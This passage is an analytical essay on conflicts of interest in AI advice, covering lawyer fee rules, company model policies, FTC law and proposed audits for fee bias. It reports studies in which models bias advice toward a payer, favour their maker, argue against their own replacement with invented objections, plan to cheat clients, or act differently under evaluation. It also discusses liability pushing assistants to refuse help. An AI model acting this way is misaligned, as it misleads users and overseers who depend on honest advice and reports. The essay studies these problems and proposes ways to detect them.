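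Dela Torre's 87 documents are an extreme example of the same pattern. When someone has a lawyer, the cost of the next motion gives them a reason to ask whether it is worth filing. A chatbot removes most of that cost for the person filing, but not for her opponent or the court. This alone could produce more filings, even if the chatbot gave perfectly balanced advice whenever anyone asked.

Outcomes are harder to judge because recent cases that have already ended are mostly the quick ones, so comparing them with all the cases from ten years ago would be misleading. Shah and Levy therefore compared cases only after the same length of time. They found that self-represented cases were not ending any faster, and that the way they ended suggested little change in quality.

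That result is some evidence against the fear that chatbots are mainly sending hopeless cases to court, since we would then expect outcomes to get worse. But it isn't very reassuring, because self-represented litigants have long done worse than people with lawyers in similar cases. Even if the new litigants do about as badly as earlier ones, many of them may have been better off not going to court.

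Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges warned or punished self-represented plaintiffs for AI-written briefs that cited fake precedents or misstated real ones. Such briefs can damage a worker's reasonable claim, so bad drafting is a separate problem from bad advice to sue.

Other people have done well with ChatGPT. Amr Abouelmagd used it to help write his motions in a custody case against his ex-wife, which he fought all the way to the US Supreme Court without a lawyer. In December 2025 Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). He also had advice from friends and court clerks, so the result can't be credited to ChatGPT alone. But he might have lost if he had followed a cautious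 assistant that told everyone without a lawyer to give up.

In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), Stanford law professor David Engstrom says that many people without lawyers face a bank, a corporate landlord or the government and cannot afford legal help. He thinks policymakers should take account of a tool that is "less than perfect" if the alternative is no help at all. Licensing rules protect clients from incompetent advisers, but they can also protect lawyers' incomes.

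This argument is stronger for some users than for others. A tenant facing eviction has no choice about being in court, and an imperfect answer to the landlord's claim is probably better than none. Dela Torre had a lawyer and a settlement. Without ChatGPT's help, she could have done nothing, leaving the case closed and keeping the money she had already received.

The court data can't distinguish between these situations, and they omit anyone who decides not to sue after a chatbot says the claim is too old. If assistants were talking a million people out of bad lawsuits and a few thousand into them, court records would include only the few thousand.

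## Company rules and legal duties on conflicted advice

The lawyer who told Graciela Dela Torre that her case was closed had to follow his state's professional rules, and the state could have punished him for breaking them. OpenAI set ChatGPT's rules and also decides what to do when the model breaks them.

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association publishes. The Model Rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted them, and states often change the details.

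### How the rules for lawyers treat fees and advice

Under Rule 2.1, a lawyer must exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. According to the official comment, she shouldn't hold back even if the client won't like the answer. The client makes the main decisions under Rule 1.2, including whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead. A lawyer who would earn more per hour from a quick settlement therefore can't accept one against the client's wishes, although she can still persuade the client to expect less.

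Those two rules regulate advice and decisions, whatever the fee. Rule 1.5 bans unreasonable fees and requires contingency agreements to be in writing, signed by the client, and to state the percentages for settlement, trial and appeal. Even if a lawyer gets 25 percent for settling and 40 percent after a trial, the extra hours a trial takes could make him prefer to settle. His client won't learn this from the agreement, and the percentages might lead her to expect him to favor trial.

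Rule 1.5 also bans contingency fees for defending criminal cases. Suppose a defense lawyer would earn $20,000 for an acquittal and nothing otherwise. The prosecutor offers probation, and a trial would bring a 20% chance of acquittal and an 80% chance of five years in prison. The lawyer would earn nothing if the client took the offer, but $4,000 on average from a trial, before counting the time it takes. Most defendants would want their lawyer to recommend probation. The ban removes the lawyer's financial reason to advise against it. But the rule permits flat fees, which in North Carolina seem to have pushed defendants toward pleading guilty.

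The comment to Rule 1.5 comes closest to a general rule on fee bias. It warns lawyers against fee agreements that might lead them to cut their work short improperly, and against running up hourly bills with wasteful procedures. Comments offer guidance but don't bind lawyers as the rules do. Under Rule 1.8, someone other than the client may pay the lawyer only if the client gives informed consent and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment. A similar rule for AI assistants would let advertisers pay for the service but not influence the answers.

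State authorities enforce these rules, usually under the supervision of the state's highest court, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to the loss of the lawyer's license. The fee rules are much easier to enforce than the advice rules. An investigator can quickly check whether a client signed a contingency agreement. But a lawyer who gives an overly pessimistic forecast may leave no record of it, and the client who settles for too little sees no reason to complain.

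### What AI companies promise

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI or any other company that provides language models. The section containing this rule dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses can switch it off.

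OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade from the free plan. The user mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails. A good answer compares the plans and adds that the free one may be enough, even though this could cost OpenAI a sale. OpenAI's example of a bad answer tells the user to upgrade.

The rule doesn't cover the revenue of businesses that build on OpenAI's models. In another example, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers toward the shop's own products. If a customer asks for a competitor's product, OpenAI considers it correct for the assistant to refuse and offer a similar one from the shop. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT intentionally less objective, but that promise covers only OpenAI's own products. The booking site in the flight experiments could therefore tell an OpenAI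 model to favor sponsors without obviously breaking the rule or the promise.

A ban on revenue as a goal for the model also does not settle how OpenAI chooses among models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI goes further and describes its own commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because this commitment concerns the company's intentions, it would rule out deliberately training a model to prolong hopeless lawsuits, but not doing so by accident. The sycophantic update in 2025 seems to have been an accident of this kind. The commitment's effect also depends on how OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, since a user who enjoys hearing that her case is strong may look satisfied in the usage figures even if it is weak.

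OpenAI also points out that the document describes the model, not the whole product. In January 2026, the company shortened ChatGPT's default thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened a longer setting by mistake, then restored it on February 4. Shorter thinking presumably also saves OpenAI money. As with Claude Code's lower default, the change could affect how soon a model gives up on a problem, and a rule about the model's goals wouldn't cover a change like this.

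OpenAI's rules for agents bear more directly on whether to continue. The October 2025 version says an agent and its user must share an understanding of a task's limits, which can include a maximum cost, and the agent must ask before exceeding them. In the $300 programming task, an agent with a $40 budget would have to stop after two runs and ask for more money. The buyer would still have to rely on the agent's estimate of whether a third run was worth paying for.

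In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the basic prohibitions and the order of authority essentially unchanged. Under the new version, the model should point out consequences the user has overlooked and then leave the decision to the user, much as the rules for lawyers divide responsibility between lawyer and client.

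One change might matter for billing. The earlier version instructed models to limit the side effects of their work, and it noted that even generating tokens can use up the user's time and money. No one could override that section, but OpenAI has now moved it to a level that users can override. In the earlier version, businesses could override rules at that level too. If they still can, a company that earns more from longer runs could tell its agent to give less weight to the customer's bill. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also passes on a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

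In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or aim for engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when a programmer wants working code rather than a lesson in writing it. Anthropic also wants Claude to give the company's interests no special weight in its advice, except that Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm its behavior could cause the company. The exception is presumably meant for lawsuits and scandals, not lost subscriptions, but "financial" is broad enough to include both.

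Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. Good character might help in situations no rule covers. A rule is easier to check, since a tester can ask a model about upgrading and see whether it pushes the paid plan.

When OpenAI announced its first advertising tests on January 16, 2026, it also promised that ads would be clearly labeled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The last promise would help a desperate borrower only if OpenAI's systems recognized the conversation as sensitive.

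| Rules | Who checks them | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| State rules for lawyers | State authorities, usually after a complaint | A penalty, up to loss of the license |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mainly OpenAI, partly with tests it has published | OpenAI changes the model or the document |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic can retrain the model |
| OpenAI's promises about ads | OpenAI; outsiders can check labels and placement | Loss of users' trust, and possibly a government case for deception |

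OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. When training accidentally teaches a model to break it, the company treats this as a serious bug and fixes either the model's behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the rule was bad. But unlike a lawyer, a company under pressure to earn more could respond to a broken rule by rewriting it.

### US law on deceptive practices

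Publishing a promise can also expose a company to legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, which roughly means that it could affect what the consumer chooses. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anybody, so accidentally breaking a definite promise could count as deception.

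The law applies fairly well to hidden sponsorship. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has objected to rankings that look objective but depend on who paid. In 2020, for example, LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle charges that it had sold places in its rankings. An assistant that recommends the more expensive flight without mentioning the airline's payment does much the same. Wu and colleagues also link hidden prices and repeated prompts that wear users down to practices the FTC has criticized.

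The law is less clear about cases where the provider itself gains from the advice and there is no sponsor to disclose. A proposed policy statement that the FTC published on July 1, 2026 might help, although the commission wrote it in response to President Trump's order to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models". In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, and it singled out a Colorado law that it thought pushed them to do so. It argued that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict.

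The legal theory is broader than that purpose. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the statement focuses on whether companies design AI systems to pursue undisclosed objectives that differ from the ones users reasonably expect. Steptoe, another law firm, sees it as extending deception law from what companies claim about a model to how they design and optimize it. A company that secretly trained its assistant to prolong conversations would seem to fit that description.

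Stanford Law School's commentary on the Dela Torre case makes this argument, because she had not asked for an assistant that would try to keep her talking. It acknowledges that the FTC never mentions engagement or sycophancy, so applying the statement to them is the commentator's inference. Anyone making the claim would still have to identify a misleading statement or omission, show what a reasonable consumer expected, and show that the statement or omission mattered to her choices.

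The inference is a reasonable reading of the wording but a weaker prediction of what the commission will do, since it was mainly worried about ideology and state laws. Proof would also be difficult without the provider's training records. The FTC can demand documents in an investigation, while users would first have to get a lawsuit past a motion to dismiss.

Even a successful case might lead only to better disclosure. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do, provided it makes clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones consumers asked for or would expect. A provider could therefore carry on as before after announcing that its assistant aims to keep subscribers. Disclosure had mixed results among human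 advisers, and a general notice about engagement would be even harder to act on than a commission stated in rupees, because users couldn't tell which answers this aim had affected.

The proposal also has limited legal force. The law firm BCLP (2026) says policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The commission would still have to bring a case and persuade a judge. For a first violation of Section 5, it can generally obtain an order to stop but not a fine, though it can seek fines if the company later disobeys the order.

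The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the proposed statement in a comment to the FTC. EFF (2026) argued that the statement violates the First Amendment, exceeds the FTC's authority, and is so vague that officials could use it to pressure AI companies informally. It added that every model reflects its developers' choices, so the FTC has no unaltered version to compare it with.

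That last objection is strong against a general demand for accuracy but weaker against a charge of fee bias. An investigator can test for fee bias by comparing a model's advice with and without the financial interest, which doesn't require a perfectly neutral model.

Some legislators have tried to regulate engagement directly. California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that keep up a humanlike relationship with the user, requires that minors be reminded regularly to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. The law excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service or productivity, so it would rarely apply to advice about a lawsuit or a failing software project.

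### A duty of loyalty for AI providers

Deception law mostly concerns whether a company was truthful about its aims, while a fiduciary duty, like the one proposed for American financial advisers, would limit what those aims could be.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known version of this idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Balkin argued that online services in general should owe their users duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, though lighter, because they also know a great deal about their users and ask to be trusted. Governments already regulate what doctors and lawyers tell clients without violating the First Amendment, so Balkin thought they could hold online companies to comparable duties. That could answer part of EFF's objection, if courts accepted that an AI provider and its user have a similar relationship of trust.

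Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, gave an example close to fee bias. A map service shouldn't accept $20 from a pancake restaurant to send a driver past it and call that the best route, though the service could still sell ads. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre, Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner, applied similar reasoning to AI. It proposed that developers design AI systems to minimize conflicts of interest with the people they serve and to make any remaining conflicts visible.

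In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that a company funded by advertising could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and it often profits at its users' expense. Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law while pursuing profits, so a legal duty to users would come first. That seems right as a matter of law, but directors would still gain from breaches that nobody could detect.

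AI assistants also often serve several parties at once. A traveler using an assistant on a booking site deals with the site, which writes the assistant's instructions, and indirectly with the company that trained the model. Lawyers are in a similar position when an insurance company pays for a driver's defense, but they owe their loyalty to the driver as their client. A law could likewise make the booking site responsible for its instructions and the model's provider responsible for how it trained the model.

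That solution is less convincing when the paying customer has a legitimate say in the advice. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant whether to continue a project that the employer would like to cancel. Stopping might save the company money but deprive the employee of a promotion. An assistant loyal to the employee would be advising against the employer's interests on the employer's own system. A workable duty would let employers set an assistant's goals but forbid the provider from adding its own.

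Users rarely know that they received bad advice, which would make enforcement difficult, as it does with the advice rules for lawyers. Courts sometimes respond by making the fiduciary prove that a conflicted transaction was fair. A provider that charges by the token might then have to show that the charge doesn't make its model recommend extra work, and judges would need a standard for deciding whether it had. Stanford Law School raises a similar difficulty about ordering OpenAI to stop practicing law, because a court would have to specify which answers the model must refuse and how to measure compliance.

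The duty could also make assistants refuse too much. Suppose a tenant asks whether to fight an eviction, and the answer is worth $400 to her on average, even allowing for mistakes. If 2% of such answers lead to a successful $5,000 claim against the provider, each answer costs it $100 in expected damages. A $20 monthly subscription doesn't cover that, so the provider would do better to have the assistant tell every tenant to see a lawyer, including those who can't afford one.

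Limiting the duty to loyalty would reduce this problem. The provider would be liable for favoring its own revenue but not for honest mistakes, although it would still have to pay to defend itself when some users claimed that a mistake was disloyal. But a narrow duty would probably miss a model that sincerely encourages everyone because users rated encouragement highly, much as a fiduciary duty would do little about financial advisers who buy for themselves the same poor funds they recommend. Adding a duty of competence would cover that model, but it would also give the provider a reason, once again, to refuse to advise the tenant. She would then have trouble holding anyone responsible, because the harm from not receiving advice is even harder to prove.

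## Testing an assistant for fee bias and designing it out

To enforce a duty of loyalty, somebody would have to show that a provider's revenue had changed its assistant's advice. This is easier to test in an AI assistant than in a lawyer because an auditor can ask the assistant the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, changing only what it reads about money.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this with the provider's own earnings, so the test described here is a proposal that borrows from published experiments.

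### A test that changes only the fee

Suppose the first run of the $300 programming task has failed, and the user asks the assistant whether to pay $20 for another. Every version of the prompt gives the same price. The versions differ only in where the $8 goes that is left after covering the run's cost.

| Version | Who gets the $8 | What fee bias would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to continue | The provider | More advice to continue |
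| Paid to stop | Another company, which pays the provider $8 if the user stops | More advice to stop |
| No stake | Another company | (the comparison for the other versions) |
| Unstated | The prompt doesn't mention it | (shows the assistant's ordinary advice) |

The user's price is kept fixed across versions of the test so that a reasonable response to price isn't mistaken for fee bias. It would be simpler to tell the assistant in one version that its provider charges by the token and in another that the provider sells subscriptions. But a subscriber pays nothing extra for another run, so an honest assistant should be more willing to tell her to continue.

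The auditor also needs cases with a known best answer. The user should pay $20 for a chance at $300 only if the chance is above about 6.7%. To estimate the chance, the auditor could let the agent try each task another 100 times before the test, then show the assistant only the record of the first failure. In some tasks, the best answer would be to escalate to a stronger, more expensive model, because it usually succeeds and the original model almost never does.

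An auditor can establish the right answer more cheaply by planting the obstacles, as Chen and colleagues did. The auditor then knows which obstacles only outside help can remove and which will clear on a retry. For lawsuits, an auditor could write pairs of case files that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the client signed a release.

The test should include about as many cases where the user should continue or escalate as cases where she should stop. An assistant that always recommended stopping would show no fee bias, because its advice would never change, but it would be wrong whenever she should continue or escalate. Some cases should also be close, because a biased assistant may still give the right answer when a run has no chance of success but the wrong one when the chance is 4%.

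In a few cases, the next step should be work that the user's own employee would do, so that the provider earns nothing from it. If the sentence about the $8 changes the advice in these cases too, its wording is the cause, and the auditor should subtract that change from the main result.

The assistant should first estimate the chance of success, then give its recommendation in a fixed format that a program can read. The auditor would also count how many risks from a prewritten list the assistant mentions, and record whether it offers to do more paid work. An assistant could give the same recommendation in every version and still steer the user by leaving out a risk when its provider profits from the run.

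A human or AI judge has to count the risks and offers in each reply, and shouldn't know which version produced it. Small mistakes at this stage can ruin the result. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the flight experiment, they set one AI judge's output limit so low that it was cut off before reaching a verdict. They measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when they had expected about 65%.

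### The closest published experiment

*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should fund or cut an investment, either a research program or a marketing campaign. The CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company would miss the target by $30,000 unless it cut the investment. In the other half, it would reach the target anyway. Two sentences specified whether the model reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor.

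When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the CEO cut an extra 8.1% of the budget, and models that reported to the auditor cut an extra 4.3%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is small and statistically borderline, even with 5,757 trials. The bonus made no detectable difference to advice on buying equipment, which wouldn't have affected operating income. In a follow-up where the models always reported to the CEO, the effect was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the CEO and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

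This is good evidence that some models adjust advice on whether to continue an investment to suit somebody's pay, without being told to. However, the models were fairly old, and only five of the eight clearly responded to the CEO's bonus. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not. The CEO would also be reading the advice, so the effect may have been sycophancy towards the reader. In a fee-variation test, the provider that stands to gain isn't part of the conversation, so the effect could easily be smaller.

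*The Missing Red Line* (2026) put models under five levels of commercial pressure, from a neutral prompt to an order to close the sale. Those prompts told the models what to do, so they test obedience more than fee bias. An auditor could still use levels, raising the provider's share from $1 to $4 to $8 to see whether the advice changes with the amount.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose an assistant recommends stopping in 40% of trials when its provider has no stake and in 35% when the provider earns $8 from continuing. The number of trials needed in each version is

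*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.40 and 0.35. A *z*₁ of 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and a *z*₂ of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 trials in each version. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38% would take about 9,300 in each.

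At Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Fable 5.2, a trial that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs about 22 cents, so two versions of the test would cost about $640. Finding the true odds costs far more. Running a single task 100 extra times at $20 a run costs $2,000, which is a good reason to use small tasks or planted obstacles.

The formula assumes independent trials, and 30 runs of the same 49 cases are not independent. If an assistant nearly always gives the same answer to a given case, the thirtieth run adds almost no information. Using the same cases in every version helps because differences between cases cancel out. But the fee might change the advice in only a few close cases, so several hundred cases with a few runs each would be much better than 49 cases with 30 runs each.

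Misreading the replies also increases the number of trials needed. If a judge misread 10% of the recommendations in each direction, the rates would appear as 42% and 38%, and the test would need about 2,350 trials in each version.

### Changing what the user hopes to hear

A Stanford Law School commentary on the Dela Torre case proposes a related test for sycophancy. Two users give the assistant the same facts and the same neutral task, such as assessing a lawyer's letter, but only one hints that she hopes the letter is wrong. The tester then compares the two responses' conclusions, confidence, cited legal authorities, treatment of unfavorable law, and recommended actions.

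The tester then changes a fact that should matter. If the client had never signed the release, for example, the assistant should be much more willing to say that she can continue her case. Without this step, an assistant that gave everyone the same answer would pass. The proposal also counts automatic disagreement as a defect and scores a refusal to engage as an answer. It recommends testing whole conversations, because an assistant can answer one question well and still drift toward the user's view over twenty questions.

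An assistant can be biased even if its advice doesn't change with the user's hopes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models can steer users toward the model's own opinion, whatever the user's view. On questions about student debt and drug pricing, all of Grok's replies opened with "No." An assistant with a fixed preference for continuing would likewise give the same advice whatever the user hoped, so a tester would detect the bias only by changing the facts.

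The two tests complement each other. A subscription might lead a provider to train an assistant that agrees with everyone, and such an assistant might not react to a sentence about an $8 margin. The preference test would detect the tendency to agree, but it couldn't show whether the provider's revenue was the cause.

### Bias that is the same in every version

The most serious weakness of the fee-variation test is that it can't detect a bias that training has built in. Suppose an honest assistant would recommend stopping in 40% of trials, but training has reduced this to 25%. If the rate stays at 25% regardless of the financial details in the prompt, the test shows no effect. Comparing the assistant's recommendations with the known answers would show that it recommends continuing too often, but not whether revenue or something else in its training caused this.

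The assistant may also recognize the test. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that models' values biased their numerical estimates less, on average, when a note identified the prompt as an evaluation. An auditor could make the test less obvious by putting the margin in a price list among other documents, much as So and Imas put the bonus in a compensation summary.

Betley and colleagues also devised a way to detect some of the bias that comes from training. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude's responses often mentioned its conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that this had affected the estimate.

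Another of their tests was close to advice on whether to continue. A user asked for research to help her decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude models described the research as more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when Anthropic was the current employer. The prompt contained no instruction to favor Anthropic, so the bias probably came from training, although the models may have learned it for reasons unrelated to revenue.

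An auditor could apply the same method with two versions of a prompt, one in which a user asks whether to buy another run from the assistant's own provider and one in which the run comes from a rival. Both prompts would have to state the same price and past success rate, because otherwise the assistant might have good reasons to prefer one provider.

Comparing providers is less informative. ChatGPT carries ads and Claude doesn't, but they also differ in training data, rules and typical users. Company culture may matter too, since *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that only some companies' models downplay their maker's controversies. A better test would compare how strongly each assistant favors options that do and don't involve a purchase. If ads biased ChatGPT's advice, it should lean further than Claude toward options that involve a purchase, but not toward the others.

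Several companies can also host the same downloadable model and charge for it in different ways. Any difference in its advice would then have to come from their instructions or settings. Comparing their versions can't detect bias from training, but it would help rule out the other explanations.

A pricing change offers another way to test for fee bias. Suppose the share of responses advising users to stop fell from 40% to 34% after one provider introduced ads, and from 40% to 37% at a provider that didn't. The method used for North Carolina's counties would attribute the extra 3-point drop to the ads. But companies often release new models around the same time, and a new source of revenue might take a year to influence training. Lee could check the North Carolina result against random groups of counties, but there are too few large AI providers to estimate how often a 3-point gap would appear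 by chance.

Auditors would have to collect the "before" answers in advance, because companies retire old models. Old records are also harder to manipulate. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* makes this point about bills, which an auditor can check using data from before the provider knew of the audit. However, the paper's strongest guarantees require special access to the provider's model. The most direct test of advice, training one model with a commercial signal and another without it, also requires such access.

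Bias can also affect how hard an agent works. In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. An agent could give an honest forecast after putting in little effort, as a flat-fee lawyer might.

### Limits set before the work begins

The simplest protection is for the user and the agent to agree on a forecast and a stopping rule before work starts. The forecast may still be biased, but a business or regulator with records of many tasks can check it.

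A stopping rule works best when software enforces it. Zhang and colleagues used software that forced agents to answer once they had judged five search results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over working and failing search tools, rose from 50% to 60%. Four downloadable models all did worse when the rule was only written in the prompt. With enforcement, the agents stopped at the same point even when their budget doubled.

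That rule relied on the agent's own judgment of the results, which a provider that benefits from longer searches could distort. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows how this can happen in a service that generates several answers to one question and stops when they satisfy an agreed rule. A dishonest provider can choose which answers to report so that every extra one seems necessary. The stopping rule should therefore depend on something the buyer can check, such as whether a program passes the buyer's own tests.

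Stopping early can reduce success on hard tasks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, had AI models play employees who supervised a coding agent. Some had instructions to keep asking for more work, and others to get a correct result cheaply. The economical supervisors used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the others, and solved almost the same share of tasks (48.2% against 48.8%). On hard tasks, however, they solved only 25%, while the others solved almost 40%.

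Part of the problem may be the goal that Xu and colleagues recommend, verified successes per dollar. In the $300 programming task, a second run costs as much as the first but has half the chance of success, so it lowers that ratio. An agent trying to maximize the ratio would stop after one run, even though two more would be worth their cost. A better rule is to compare the cost of the next run with the value of what it might achieve.

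It is also hard to tell partway through a run whether it will fail. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that restarting runs based on early signs of failure raised the share of solved tasks by at most 2 percentage points over restarting the same number of runs at random. Anyone selling a stopping rule should have to show that it works better than a random one.

Spending caps are easy to enforce because they require no forecast. But agents tend to treat a stated budget as a target, so a generous cap may produce a larger bill. A tight cap prevents some worthwhile attempts. In the programming task, a $20 cap would rule out a second run worth $10 to the user. Because the first run fails 80% of the time, the cap would cost her $8 on average.

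For legal questions, Stanford Law School proposes limits that depend on the stakes. The assistant would ask for missing facts and present the counterarguments before giving a personal recommendation or drafting something for the user to file. It would stop and refer the user to a lawyer if the conversation showed that the user faced a deadline, had a final judgment against them or already had a lawyer. This would probably have helped Dela Torre, who had a lawyer, but it would remove the only help available to a tenant with a deadline and no money.

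### Asking somebody who gains nothing

A user could also ask a different assistant whether to continue. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how much an adviser's position can matter. In the role of a system already in use, a small OpenAI model argued against its own replacement, citing integration and compliance problems that the prompt hadn't mentioned. With the same numbers but no stake in the result, the model recommended the upgrade.

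Second opinions of this kind can be cheap. A fourth run of the programming task costs the user $12.50 more than it is worth, so a $1 opinion pays for itself if it prevents at least 8% of such mistakes. But the same model with a neutral prompt would still have any bias from its training. A rival company's model might not share that bias, though the rival gains if the user abandons the first agent and hires its own. The company providing the second opinion should therefore receive a fixed fee and be ineligible to take over the work.

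A stricter version separates diagnosis from treatment, so the company that advises on a project never carries it out. This duplicates work, because an agent often has to read most of the code to judge whether a repair is possible, and a second agent would then have to read it again. The adviser could also accept referral payments, which would reintroduce commission, or skimp on the diagnosis because its fee is fixed. Field evidence on whether this separation improves AI advice seems to be lacking.

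### Prices, training and release decisions

Another remedy is to make every recommendation equally profitable. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, model an expert who knows whether the client needs a major or a minor treatment. If the expert also sets the prices, monitoring the expert's advice more closely generally doesn't help clients. But when both treatments are equally profitable, the expert can disclose everything without losing profit. A small cut in the price of one treatment can then hurt the client, because it gives the expert a reason to push the other, more profitable one.

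In the programming task, the provider could sell each run at its $12 cost and charge a separate $8 for the advice. Continuing would then be worthwhile for the user whenever the chance of success was above 4%, which is also the threshold at which a run is worthwhile for the user and provider combined. But if the provider charged $8 for new advice after every failure, it would again gain from recommending another run. To avoid this, it would have to charge for advice once for the whole project, and as with other flat fees, it might then put little effort into the advice.

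Equal profits kept neither Claude nor GPT-5.1 honest in the credence-goods game. When Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, told GPT-5.1 to maximize its own earnings, it typically set prices that gave it a profit of 3 on either treatment, yet it still planned to cheat clients. Telling experts to maximize total earnings instead removed most of the dishonesty, but they charged so little that they lost money, so no business would copy that instruction exactly.

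Instructions can also reduce the effect of a specific conflict of interest. So and Imas told models that the CEO's bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation. In the four models they could still test, this reduced the bonus's effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to identify conflicts before recommending did much less. An instruction that names the conflict is easy to add, but whoever writes it has to know about the conflict, and an operator that profits from the conflict has no reason to name it.

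The remaining remedy is to keep revenue out of the decisions that shape the model. Staff who choose training rewards and approve new versions would see how well the model advises people, but not how it affects renewals, ad sales or time spent in the app. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) explains that correcting bad answers afterward isn't enough, because the developer still has an interest in engagement and makes every later decision under the same conflict.

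This separation would make some mistakes harder to find, because people often leave a product when its answers are poor. Rather than ignore all usage data, the company could let staff study complaints and cancellations to find errors, while forbidding them to reward the model for ratings or renewals. To replace those signals, it could ask users six months later how the lawsuit or project turned out, although many wouldn't reply and those who did might not know whether stopping would have been better.

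Outsiders would also need a way to check that the separation was real. A company could promise to publish the results of the fee and preference tests with each release and to withhold any model that failed either one. But its executives would still see the revenue figures eventually, and if a candid model lost subscribers, they could replace it without mentioning money to the people who trained its successor.
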